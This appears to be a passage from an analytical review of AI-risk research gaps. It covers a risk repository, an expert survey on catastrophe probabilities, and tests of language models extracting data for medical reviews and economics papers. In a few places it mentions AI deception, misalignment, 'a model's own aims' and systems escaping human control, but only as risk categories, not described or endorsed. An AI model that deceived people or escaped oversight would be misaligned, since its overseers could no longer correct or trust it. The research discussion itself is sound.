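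Most of the available data are about the amount of harm. A survey in late 2025 collected experts' ratings of the 24 risks used in the AI Governance Map, and a related database records how often authors list each risk.

### How often authors list each risk

That database is the AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The team built it from published papers and reports that divide the risks of AI into types. Their searches in April 2024 and early consultations with experts produced 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped reading after 7,945, when they were no longer finding anything useful. The software had ranked one paper that the team already considered essential several thousand places further down, and they reached it only after switching to another ranking program.

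The first version of the repository, released in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. Experts have since suggested more, and it now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To group the risks, the team started with an existing list of risks from language models and revised it whenever a risk did not fit. This produced 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. One person coded each risk, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

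*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, which draws 1,612 risks from 65 documents and reports the share of documents that mention each subdomain. The most common are unfair discrimination (63 per cent), loss of privacy (59 per cent), and weapons and cyberattacks (57 per cent). AI welfare appears in 3 per cent, multi-agent risks in 5 per cent, and the loss of a shared reality through personalised misinformation in 16 per cent. In the 2026 version, multi-agent risks still appear in only 7 per cent.

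The share of documents that mention a risk is a better measure of coverage than its share of all the risks listed, because an author who divides toxic content into ten types adds ten entries to the list. Toxic content makes up 8 per cent of all the risks, one of the highest figures, but only a third of the documents mention it.

The repository counts mentions of risks in lists rather than studies of them. An author can list environmental harm without collecting any data on it. Interpretability made up 35 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, yet lack of transparency or interpretability accounts for only 3 per cent of the risks in the repository. The repository also excludes documents about a single category of risk, such as a long report on multi-agent risks alone. The low figure for multi-agent risks therefore shows that general lists tend to leave them out, though other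 documents may cover them at length.

### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

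For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The experts also judged who was most exposed to each risk (mostly users and the public) and who should deal with it (mostly developers of general-purpose models, and governments).

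A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is much lower than the death threshold. The two would be equivalent only if each death counted as a $100,000 loss, and US regulators use a value roughly 100 times higher. An expert thinking about financial losses could therefore give a high probability without expecting mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

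MIT FutureTech has published the wording of its survey question, which asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a risk. One expert objected that it was unclear whether to count all of the harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI. This choice could change the ratings for fraud or unemployment a lot, because both existed long before AI.

Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With cost-effective measures, five remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9 to the power of 18). But the experts did not estimate this combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn that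 the outcomes are probably correlated. A single disaster could also belong to several categories.

The probabilities may be too high. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a far worse catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a figure of 20 per cent could be 2 per cent. The estimates are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting them.

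### Which gaps remain

The five risks below had the highest average severity in the survey. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little.

| Risk | Classifications that list it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures (95% interval) | Chance with cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
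| Power centralisation | 41% | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The average subdomain appears in about 35 per cent of classifications. The subdomain covering weapons and cyberattacks is well above that average, and the one covering false information is close to it, so neither looks neglected in the classifications.

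Dangerous capabilities look neglected largely because of how the team coded risks. This subdomain covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a model's own aims. The weapons and cyberattacks subdomain covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both, but the team put each risk in only one subdomain. Between 57 and 82 per cent of the classifications list at least one of the two, depending on how many list both.

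Power centralisation appears in the lists more often than average, but the AI Governance Map places it among the risks that laws and policies cover least. If there is a gap, it is in policy, and competition law that the map omits may partly fill it.

Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release AI systems before they are safe, remain the clearest mismatch between coverage and expert ratings. Only about a fifth of classifications list them, although experts rated no other risk as more severe. Some authors may treat a race between developers as a cause of other risks and so leave it off their lists. Economists and scholars of international relations also study such races, so a gap map would need to cover those fields before it could show that the topic is under-studied.

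The comparison is inconclusive for AI welfare, the risk listed least often. None of the ten areas of harm on the survey's scale covered harm to an AI system. Experts found the question hard to interpret, and Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main figures. They warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

Multi-agent risks are nearly as rare in the lists, but they were not among the five most severe risks or the five that stayed above 10 per cent with cost-effective measures. The argument for more research on them rests mainly on Slattery and colleagues' prediction that AI systems will increasingly act on their own and interact with one another.

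### Proposed remedies

A risk can be severe and widely discussed even if people have proposed few ways to reduce it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 proposed measures extracted from 13 documents, including the International AI Safety Report 2025 and a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It sorts them into 23 types, such as staged deployment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

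The database does not show how many measures address each risk, because the team grouped measures by the action they involve rather than the risk they would reduce. The team tried grouping them by risk but found that other groupings fit more of the measures. Many measures apply to almost any risk. Whistleblower protection, for example, would belong in nearly every row of a map organized by risk, or in none.

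The measures could be partially counted by risk, since seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to risks, and those seven supply 539 of the 831 measures. But the database includes any proposed measure meant to reduce a risk, whether or not anyone has tested it, so a row with 50 entries could contain no evidence.

The 23 types suggest that few proposals may address competition between developers. Several types concern model security and one concerns environmental impact, but none is specifically about competition. Most are steps a single organisation can take, which would do little to stop a race, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

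The experts nevertheless thought that cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics from 17 to 7 per cent. That is a relative fall of 58 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 39 per cent for power centralisation. The survey did not define the measures, so each expert may have imagined something different. If the experts are right that such measures would work, research money would be better spent on identifying them than on another estimate of the danger from competitive dynamics.

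### Experts who read the same literature

The survey's results depend on who took part. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public form and professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a survey. Among participants whose region is known, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, while 17 people were from Asia and two from Africa. Only nine participants worked at leading AI companies, which hold much of the unpublished evidence.

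One comparison suggests that specialists don't always overrate their own subject. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 when all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th in severity as rated by the experts who knew that subject. The two questions differ, since a person can worry about a harm that the severity scale captures badly, but the result shows that the ranking depends on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

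A harder problem is that expert ratings are not independent of coverage. With few studies to draw on, some experts may give a little-studied risk a low score because they have seen no evidence of harm, and others may give it a high one because nothing rules the harm out. The survey also used the repository's 24 categories, and several of the same researchers led both projects. A risk that no classification mentions could not receive a rating, so it would be missing from both sides of the comparison. The Delphi method does not help with this, because sharing reasons lets experts correct a misunderstanding but not an omission they all share.

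Disagreement among experts may be a better guide to useful research than their average rating. Saeri and colleagues report that views on the chance of catastrophe varied more for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, where there are no past events to base an estimate on. A study that narrowed those differences could change decisions. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which disagreements a study could settle, or how easy each risk would be to reduce.

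Experts can also describe gaps directly in prose, as in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report notes, for example, that cases of AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how serious they are remain limited. The repository would not reveal this gap, because 40 per cent of classifications list fraud and scams, slightly more than average. A gap map could show it if one column were for measurements of how often a harm occurs. When a prose review identifies no gap on a topic, however, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers found enough evidence or never considered the topic.

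## Language models extracting data for medical reviews

The governance map, Bench-2-CoP and both counts of AI safety papers relied on a language model to read documents, and most checks of its accuracy were small. Medical researchers have better measurements of how accurately language models extract data. For a systematic review, researchers copy dozens of facts out of each study, such as the number of patients, the dose and the result. Several teams have had language models do this work and compared the answers with people's.

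### otto-SR and its human comparison

otto-SR is a program that uses language models to screen records and extract data for systematic reviews. Its developers described it in June 2025 in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues), a preprint that they have since updated. The project's web page, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, names two OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 decides which studies to include, and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

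In the extraction test, otto-SR got 93.1 per cent of the data points right, and human researchers got 79.7 per cent. The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven published reviews, or about nine per study. If otto-SR's errors were independent, it would have made at least one error in nearly half of the studies (1 − 0.931⁹ ≈ 0.47).

The correct answers began as the data in the original reviews. Adjudicators then checked these data blind, which usually means without knowing who or what had produced an answer. People make extraction mistakes too, and without adjudication a model that reads a trial correctly is marked wrong wherever the original reviewers misread it. Gartlehner (2023) tested Claude 2 on 160 data items, and Gartlehner's slides on the test report that the model found 21 minor errors in the human answers. In *Beyond human gold standards*, researchers also looked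 for human mistakes. They reread every abstract on which at least four models disagreed with the agreed human answer, and corrected the reference standard where the people had been wrong.

The figure of 79.7 per cent comes from graduate-level researchers who repeated the extraction for the study, not from the original reviewers. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao calls this a traditional "dual" workflow, which implies two people per study. They were working on other people's reviews, and a team that knows its subject and has designed its own extraction form would probably do better.

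otto-SR also screened 32,357 records from five reviews. It kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant ones, while the human researchers kept 81.7 per cent. Both correctly rejected about 98 per cent of the irrelevant ones (97.9 per cent for otto-SR). Here the correct answers were the original authors' final decisions, so if otto-SR kept an eligible study that those authors had overlooked, it counted as an error.

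The developers then had otto-SR repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. It processed 146,276 records in two days. The published quartiles imply that it missed no eligible studies in about nine of the 12 reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have appeared after the original searches. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one review lost the significant result it had.

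The first version of the preprint concluded that language models can conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The updated abstract omits both claims and states that two people verified the output used in the new analyses. They probably had many irrelevant records to remove. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1 per cent of irrelevant records, as it did in the screening test, about 3,000 would have remained alongside the 114 eligible studies.

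Justin Clark of Bond University objected in *Nature* that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review (excerpted in Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). It did not design the review, run the searches or write up the results. The updated preprint adds a test of a third task, rating each study's risk of bias.

### A person checking Claude's answers

Most review teams would want a person to check a model's answers. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this arrangement in six reviews already under way. For each of 63 studies, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, while other reviewers extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators then compared the results without knowing which method had produced each answer. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data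 Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as "enhanced human data extraction".

| 9,341 data items | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. They also had to use their own judgement to decide which errors were major.

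The time saved is a better reason to use Claude than the gain in accuracy. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy do not overlap (90.4 to 91.6 and 88.3 to 89.6), but they are too narrow unless all 9,341 items were independent. Each study supplied about 148 items, and a reader who misunderstands one table may get ten of them wrong at once. With only 63 studies, a difference of two points could be due to chance. The experiment also did not measure Claude's accuracy alone, because a person corrected its answers before anyone scored them.

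The people who worked without AI were right 89.0 per cent of the time, nine percentage points more than the human researchers in the otto-SR test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data items, but it suggests that otto-SR would have had a much smaller lead over a professional review team.

The versions of Claude in this study date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol posted in June, describes a planned comparison with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and contains no results. One team will have Claude extract data from 100 trials in children and a person check the data, while another team will work without AI. The researchers will also run Claude again after a week and after a month to see whether its answers change, and will ask it to find its own errors.

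The protocol will not count an omission as an error if both teams make it, because the adjudicator will look up the right answer only where the teams differ. If they agree on 77 per cent of items, as the two methods did in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, about 3,400 of the 4,400 independent items will go unchecked.

### Facts that models leave out

Missed items were the most common error with both methods in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. Such omissions can be far more common when nobody checks the model's output. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) compared data that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 extracted from 58 trial reports with data extracted by hand. Of about 22,000 errors, 88 per cent were missing facts and 10 per cent were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 patients instead of 17.

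The ranges in this table run from the worst of the three models to the best.

| | Recall, general prompt | Recall, prompt written for the topic | Precision, prompt written for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 21–45% | 38–76% | 81–95% |
| Study quality | 70–76% | 73–78% | 86–95% |
| Study information | 52–75% | 76–84% | 75–89% |

The data the models extracted was usually correct, but with a general prompt they missed more than half of the statistical results. Prompts written for each topic, which named the outcomes the reviewers wanted, such as bone density at the hip, raised recall by 15 points on average. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by only 2 points. These models are now old, and current ones would probably miss less.

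Using a second model as a checker may not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes. The models were much worse at noticing what a note left out than at judging what it contained, and none of the five kinds of remedy the researchers tried made them good enough to use on individual notes. Physicians did not show this gap in an experiment the paper cites, but they missed most problems of both kinds. When reviewing AI-drafted messages, they caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

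Many published figures may also be too high, because researchers often improve a prompt on the same material that they use to score it. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested models on review tasks. Researchers reported fixing the test data before they began adjusting the prompt in only one of the 440 tests in those studies. In *EviStreams* (2026), a test on 125 medical studies, the researchers state that they refined the definition of each data field on pilot papers from the same reviews that they used for scoring, and that performance on a new review without this step is untested.

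### Mentions mistaken for discussion

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a passing mention as a paper's subject. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In an earlier review, Schultz and two co-authors had judged that 18 of the articles discuss the plume substantially and 84 only mention it. Three AI tools read all 102 articles and built a database with one row per article.

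The tools copied text accurately. All 201 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code appeared word for word in the articles, as did 94 of the 101 from Google's NotebookLM.

The tools were much worse at judging how an article used the term. Codex was right for 35 per cent of the articles, NotebookLM for 36 per cent and Claude Code for 67 per cent. All three correctly labelled the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled between 34 and 66 of the passing mentions as substantial, so their precision for substantial articles was only 21 to 35 per cent. Labelling all 102 articles as substantial would have given a precision of 18 per cent.

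Codex and NotebookLM made opposite errors on another question. The review had marked seven articles as describing a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex found only one of the seven and wrongly marked no others. NotebookLM found six but also wrongly marked 33 other articles.

The researchers tested one topic, with one prompt and one run of each tool, and counted every departure from the earlier review as an error. Other topics would give different percentages. But the tools ran on 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the difficulty is not limited to the older models in the medical studies.

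Al Kalbani and colleagues also had five tools search for the articles, and the best found 42 of the 102. Much of the shortfall came from a lack of access. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex's count rose from 42 to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. Before the login, Claude Code had found none of the 11 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals. Those journals are free to read a year after publication, but the society's website blocked the tool's automated requests. The researchers warn that a gap in a tool's results may reflect such barriers rather than a lack of literature.

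### Which errors change a gap map

When a team pools trial results, a model that reads a 12 per cent fall in injuries as a 21 per cent fall will make the pooled estimate wrong. The same error would not change a gap map of road safety, because the study stays in the cell for its intervention and outcome, and the map does not show the size of the effect.

An omission can create a false primary gap in the map. If a model misses that a study measured injuries as well as speed, the study is left out of the injuries column, and a cell that should hold only that study appears empty. A misjudged category can put a study in the wrong cell or fill a cell that should be empty. If a paper on speed cameras mentions driver education in its introduction and a model records both, the paper is wrongly added to the driver education row. How much these errors distort the whole map depends on how many studies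 each cell should hold.

The medical figures therefore cannot be used directly as error rates for a map. Many of the omissions that Li and colleagues counted would do no harm, because a map does not need standard deviations. Others would, because Li and colleagues also counted the details of interventions and the outcomes measured as statistical results. The same applies to the accuracy of otto-SR and Claude, because a score of 91 or 93 per cent covers all the extracted facts, including those that are not used to place a study in a map.

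A trial by Sightsavers, a charity that works to prevent blindness, should give a more direct answer. Its *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes* describes a plan to update a gap map on cataract both by hand and with AI, and to compare the two on screening, extraction and quality appraisal. The AI tools are Microsoft's Copilot 365 and a feature of the review software EPPI-Reviewer that helps people prioritise records for screening. The trial had a start date of 24 February 2026, and Sightsavers has posted no results. For now, some of the most relevant evidence comes from the EPPI Centre's finished map of AI and equity, where people checked a model's sorting and found most of it correct.

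### From trial reports to AI safety papers

Four organisations that publish or set standards for reviews have agreed on rules for using AI. They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the health research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the rules. Review authors may use AI with human oversight, but they remain responsible for the result. They must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, and must justify the choice of tool for their particular review.

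The statement sets no minimum accuracy, so each team has to decide how many errors its readers can tolerate. It also suggests using AI as an additional check. A person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes about 13 per cent of relevant studies, and a model screening the same abstracts could catch some of the missed studies.

Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to trust an evaluation of a tool more when its material resembles their own, and to pilot the tool on their own studies if they are unsure. By that standard, a model's results on medical trials are weak evidence of how well it would code AI safety papers.

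Medical trial reports are unusually uniform in format. Journals expect authors to follow a reporting checklist, and a typical report compares groups of patients on a main outcome that the researchers named in advance. Li and colleagues found that even in these reports, models could identify details in standard terms such as "blinded" more easily than patient descriptions scattered through the text. AI safety publications have no comparable format. A single publication, such as Vaid's paper on cheating, can contain many experiments, and a model would have to separate them before placing any in a grid.

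Some evidence covers less standard research. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answer 21 questions about each of 536 papers that simulate the spread of COVID-19. The models averaged 78 and 82 per cent, with partial credit for incomplete answers. Scores on individual questions ranged from 32 to 100 per cent and were lower for complex or subjective ones. The work cost less than $10 per model. People had taken about a year to do the same work.

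The human reviewers also found the questions difficult. The two reviewers of each paper gave the same answer only 74 per cent of the time, and a third person settled their differences. When people disagree this often, some of a model's "errors" are probably reasonable readings. Cinar and colleagues suggest checking whether the models agree with each other. If they do, and both differ from the human answer, the human answer may be wrong.

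In *OpenExtract* (2026), two researchers extracted 15 items from each of ten health papers and agreed with a kappa of 0.93. The best model's agreement with one of them was lower, at 0.78. The researchers had discussed how to interpret the items, which can reduce disagreement, and they note that the prompts could not fully capture those discussions. A team extracting data from AI safety papers would have to write down many such interpretations, because researchers disagree about what the main terms mean, including "safety".

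Confusing mentions with discussion could be especially harmful in an AI safety map. A researcher who tests a small model on a narrow task may begin the paper by saying that more capable systems could escape human control. If the model extracting data treats that risk as a topic of the study, it adds an entry to the loss-of-control column, which no experiment can fill. Language about governance misled the model behind the AI Governance Map in a similar way.

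Other parts of the coding should be easier to automate. The tested model's name, the benchmark and the number of runs are stated facts, and the tools in the meteorology test copied such facts very well. Judging whether a text claims that one thing causes another is harder, and researchers have tested it separately. A map team could have a model record the stated facts, each with a quotation that a program can check against the source, and have people choose the study's row and column.

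## Causal claims extracted from 44,852 economics papers

*Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025; revised February 2026) used a language model to extract causal claims from 44,852 economics papers and represent each paper's claims as a graph. Each point in a graph is a concept, and each arrow runs from a claimed cause to its claimed effect. One of the papers studies Indian firms that gained access to imported inputs when tariffs fell and then expanded their range of products. In simplified form, its graph has an arrow from tariffs to imported inputs and another from imported inputs to new products.

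A claim graph holds much the same information as a gap map. If every concept had both a row and a column, each arrow would fill one cell. A list of 800 concepts would give 639,200 ordered pairs (800 × 799), each with its own cell. Even if each of the 44,852 papers made ten claims, placed at random, about half of the cells would stay empty (e^(−448,520/639,200) ≈ 0.50).

### From a paper to nine lists of claims

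The papers are working papers, which economists circulate before a journal publishes them. In early slides on the project, Fetzer and Garg (2024) reported about 28,000 papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States and 16,000 from the Centre for Economic Policy Research in Europe. They call this "elite economics research". A claim missing from the graph may therefore appear in work by economists outside these two networks.

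GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes three separate summaries of the first 30 pages of each paper. It then extracts a list of claims from each summary three times, which gives nine lists per paper. Each entry has a cause, an effect and the method behind the claim. The model therefore misses any claim that all three summaries left out.

The lists may describe the same concept in different words, so a program matches each cause and effect to a JEL code, one of the *Journal of Economic Literature* subject codes that economists use to classify papers. The program converts each phrase and each code into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and picks the code whose vector is most similar to the phrase's. For example, "cost of living" and "inflation" are both matched to E31.

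The codes make it possible to count claims across thousands of papers, but they remove distinctions. E31, for example, covers both inflation and deflation. If one paper argues that a policy causes inflation and another argues that it causes deflation, both claims become the same arrow.

Finally, Garg and Fetzer keep a claim only if it appears in at least four of the nine lists.

### What the four-of-nine rule removes

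In an invented example of the rule's effect, a paper on small loans in villages makes five causal claims. The nine lists contain all five, plus four that the paper does not make.

| Extracted claim | Does the paper make it? | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to loans → borrowing | Yes | 9 |
| Access to loans → business investment | Yes | 8 |
| Access to loans → household spending | Yes | 6 |
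| Access to loans → school attendance | Yes | 4 |
| Access to loans → hours worked | Yes | 2 |
| Business investment → household income | No, it mentions this as a possibility | 7 |
| Household income → access to loans | No | 3 |
| Access to loans → migration | No | 1 |
| School attendance → business investment | No | 1 |

Keeping everything gives perfect recall but poor precision. A higher threshold removes errors, and correct claims along with them:

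| Lists required | Claims kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The claim about investment and income passes the four-of-nine rule because the model misreads one sentence the same way in most runs. A somewhat stricter rule, requiring a claim to appear in seven lists, would keep this error but remove two more correct claims, lowering precision to 67 per cent.

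Repetition filters out random mistakes very well. If each list had a 70 per cent chance of including a given correct claim and a 10 per cent chance of including a given error, independently of the other lists, the correct claim would pass the rule 97 per cent of the time and the error less than 1 per cent of the time.

However, the nine lists are not independent, because each summary produced three of them. A claim that appears in only one summary can normally reach at most three lists. The threshold of four therefore blocks an error introduced by a single bad summary, which is a strength of the design, but it also blocks every correct claim that only one summary mentions. If the 70 per cent chance of including the correct claim and the 10 per cent chance of including the error applied to each summary, and the model copied every claim from a summary into all three of its lists, the correct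 claim would pass 78 per cent of the time and the error 3 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini also produced all nine lists. If it tends to treat an author's speculation as a finding, it may do so in every summary, much as the AI Governance Map's model repeatedly misjudged "governance failure".

### Stated claims and design-supported claims

Economists have long made claims about cause and effect, often from theory alone. Garg and Fetzer therefore separate the claims that a paper states from those that it supports with a study design capable of identifying a cause. The designs that count include these four:

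- **Randomised controlled trials**, in which chance decides who receives a treatment.
- **Difference-in-differences**, which compares the change over time in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not affect.
- **Instrumental variables**, which use something that shifts the supposed cause and has no other route to the outcome. A researcher might use distance to the nearest college to study the effect of education on pay.
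- **Regression discontinuity**, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the mark needed for a scholarship.

Suppose three papers each argue that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The first derives the result from a mathematical model, and the second finds that employment is lower in states with higher minimum wages. Only the third, which uses difference-in-differences, makes a design-supported claim.

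The label records which method a paper used, but not how well the researchers used it. A difference-in-differences study with a badly chosen comparison group gets the same label as a careful one. Garg and Fetzer record what papers claim without judging whether the claims are true.

A newspaper passage in Marginal Revolution's *How economics is changing* (2026) reports that 7.7 per cent of claims in the economics literature were "causal" in 1990 and 32.6 per cent in 2023, but it does not mention that a claim had to be backed by one of these designs to count as causal. A reader could conclude that economists in 1990 seldom wrote about causes, when the figures show only that they seldom backed their claims with such a design.

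*EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, also relies on claims that a language model extracted from papers, but it uses stricter criteria. Its prompt defines a causal claim as one in which the authors argue that a change in one thing causes a change in another. The model must exclude correlations and purely theoretical conjectures, and prioritize claims with an empirical design. Under these instructions, the model would probably leave out the first minimum-wage paper, whereas Garg and Fetzer would keep its claim and label it as unsupported by a design.

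*EconCausal* also lists fixed effects among the designs. A fixed-effects regression typically compares each person or place with itself over time, which removes the influence of differences that never change, but not of other things that change at the same time. Many economists would hesitate to accept that alone as support for a causal claim, and a team that does accept it will count more claims as design-supported.

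Keeping both kinds of claim lets readers look for exaggeration. In a blog post, *Papers as graphs or to "sex things up"*, Fetzer describes experimenting with two graphs for a paper, one drawn from the story in its text and one from the claims it backs with evidence. If the first graph is much larger than the second, the paper may be overselling its results, though it may also openly present part of its story as interpretation.

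### How far the checks reach

In their appendix, Garg and Fetzer test whether repeated extraction runs give stable results, whether passages in the papers support the extracted claims, and whether the model's labels match hand-coded data.

Stability is the weakest evidence of accuracy among these tests. Supporting passages are stronger evidence because they make it hard for the model to invent a claim from nothing. But the sentence "investment may have raised incomes" could pass as support for the claim that investment did raise incomes. Searching for supporting passages also doesn't detect claims the model missed.

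Garg and Fetzer's third test used hand-coded data from research by Brodeur and colleagues on the methods in economics papers. The model did worse on rare methods, including randomised trials, and in some fields. When a method is rare, a few false positives can outnumber the true cases.

Mislabelling a rare method matters more for a gap map than for a trend. It hardly changes the total share of design-supported claims, but someone looking for the few randomised trials on a topic depends on those labels. Even if the method labels are correct, the model may have identified the wrong causes and effects. Researchers have separately tested how well models identify these, using texts in which people had marked the causal relations.

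According to the project's website, Causal Claims, its causal links may be incomplete and favour what the model classed as significant. The site invites authors to correct the graphs of their own papers. These corrections could expose many errors, but authors who volunteer may not be typical, and some may prefer a graph that makes their paper look better. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use model-coded data need a validation sample to assess such errors.

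### Arrows without direction or size

The model also extracted the direction and size of effects, but Garg and Fetzer left them out of their main analysis. The graphs on the project's website do not distinguish positive, negative and null effects. An arrow from microfinance to household consumption therefore means only that a paper made a claim about that relationship, not that microfinance raises consumption. One example in Fetzer and Garg's slides, a study in India, found more borrowing and investment but only limited effects on consumption.

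Keeping null results in the graph as arrows is right for finding gaps. Someone has studied the effect of microfinance on consumption, so that pair should not look empty. But these arrows can mislead a user who reads a chain of them as an explanation. If one paper finds that loans raise investment and another finds that investment has no effect on wages, the graph still has a path from loans to wages.

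Fetzer and Garg report that the share of null results in the data fell from 15 per cent in 1980 to about 8.6 per cent in 2023, possibly because of pressure to produce significant findings. Some apparent gaps may therefore be questions that economists investigated and then dropped when they found nothing.

### Why the share changed between versions

The share of design-supported claims differs between versions of the study:

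| Version | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints of November 2024 and January 2025 | about 4% | about 28% |
| Early slides | about 5% | about 28% |
| Revision of February 2026 | 7.7% | 31.7% |

In their earliest preprint, Garg and Fetzer had already analysed more than 44,000 papers from the same years, so the difference must come mainly from how they extracted, filtered and labelled the claims.

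Stricter filtering alone does not explain the figures. The revision would have had to remove half of the unsupported claims from 1990 to raise that year's share from 4 to 7.7 per cent (4 ÷ (4 + 48)). If it had also removed half of those from 2020, that year's share would have risen from 28 to about 44 per cent (28 ÷ (28 + 36)) instead of 31.7.

A change in labelling fits the figures better. If the revised procedure reclassified about 4 to 5 per cent of the formerly unsupported claims as supported, it would produce roughly the new figures for both years. This could result from a more accurate reading of the methods, a broader definition of a causal design, or a higher rate of false positives. The percentages are not enough to tell which of these happened.

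The share rose by about 24 percentage points in both versions, so that result is fairly secure. The relative rise is uncertain, since it was sevenfold in the first version and fourfold in the revision. The starting share was small, so a difference of a few points changes the ratio a lot.

A separate count supports the general trend without using a language model. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) searched about 44,000 papers for words for experimental and quasi-experimental methods. In 2024, 63 per cent of papers in applied microeconomics, which studies the behaviour of people and firms, mentioned at least one. The figure was 47 per cent in finance and 39 per cent in macroeconomics and other fields, about where applied microeconomics had been in 2008 to 2010.

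These percentages are not comparable with Garg and Fetzer's. The keyword search fully counts a paper that mentions a method once, even if the method supports only one of its ten claims or appears only in a discussion of earlier work. Many of the papers also come from the same American series. But a keyword search and a language model are likely to make different mistakes, so their agreement on the trend is some evidence that it is real.

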